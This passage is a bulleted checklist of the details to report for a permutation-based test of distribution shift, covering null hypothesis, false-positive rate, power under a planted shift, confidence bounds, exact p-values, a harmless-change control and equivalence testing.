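- the estimated effective dimension, the number of items behind that estimate, and the share of the variance in the largest direction;
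- the null hypothesis (equal means or identical distributions), the units that the test shuffled, the number of shuffles and the smallest possible p-value;
- the false-positive rate on unshifted data, with the number of repetitions;
- the planted shift, the reason for choosing it, and the power at several sample sizes;
- the estimated shift with a confidence bound, and the exact p-value, whether or not it is significant;
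- the result of the same test on a harmless change;
- for any claim that there is no meaningful shift, the margin, the reason for choosing it, and the result of an equivalence test.
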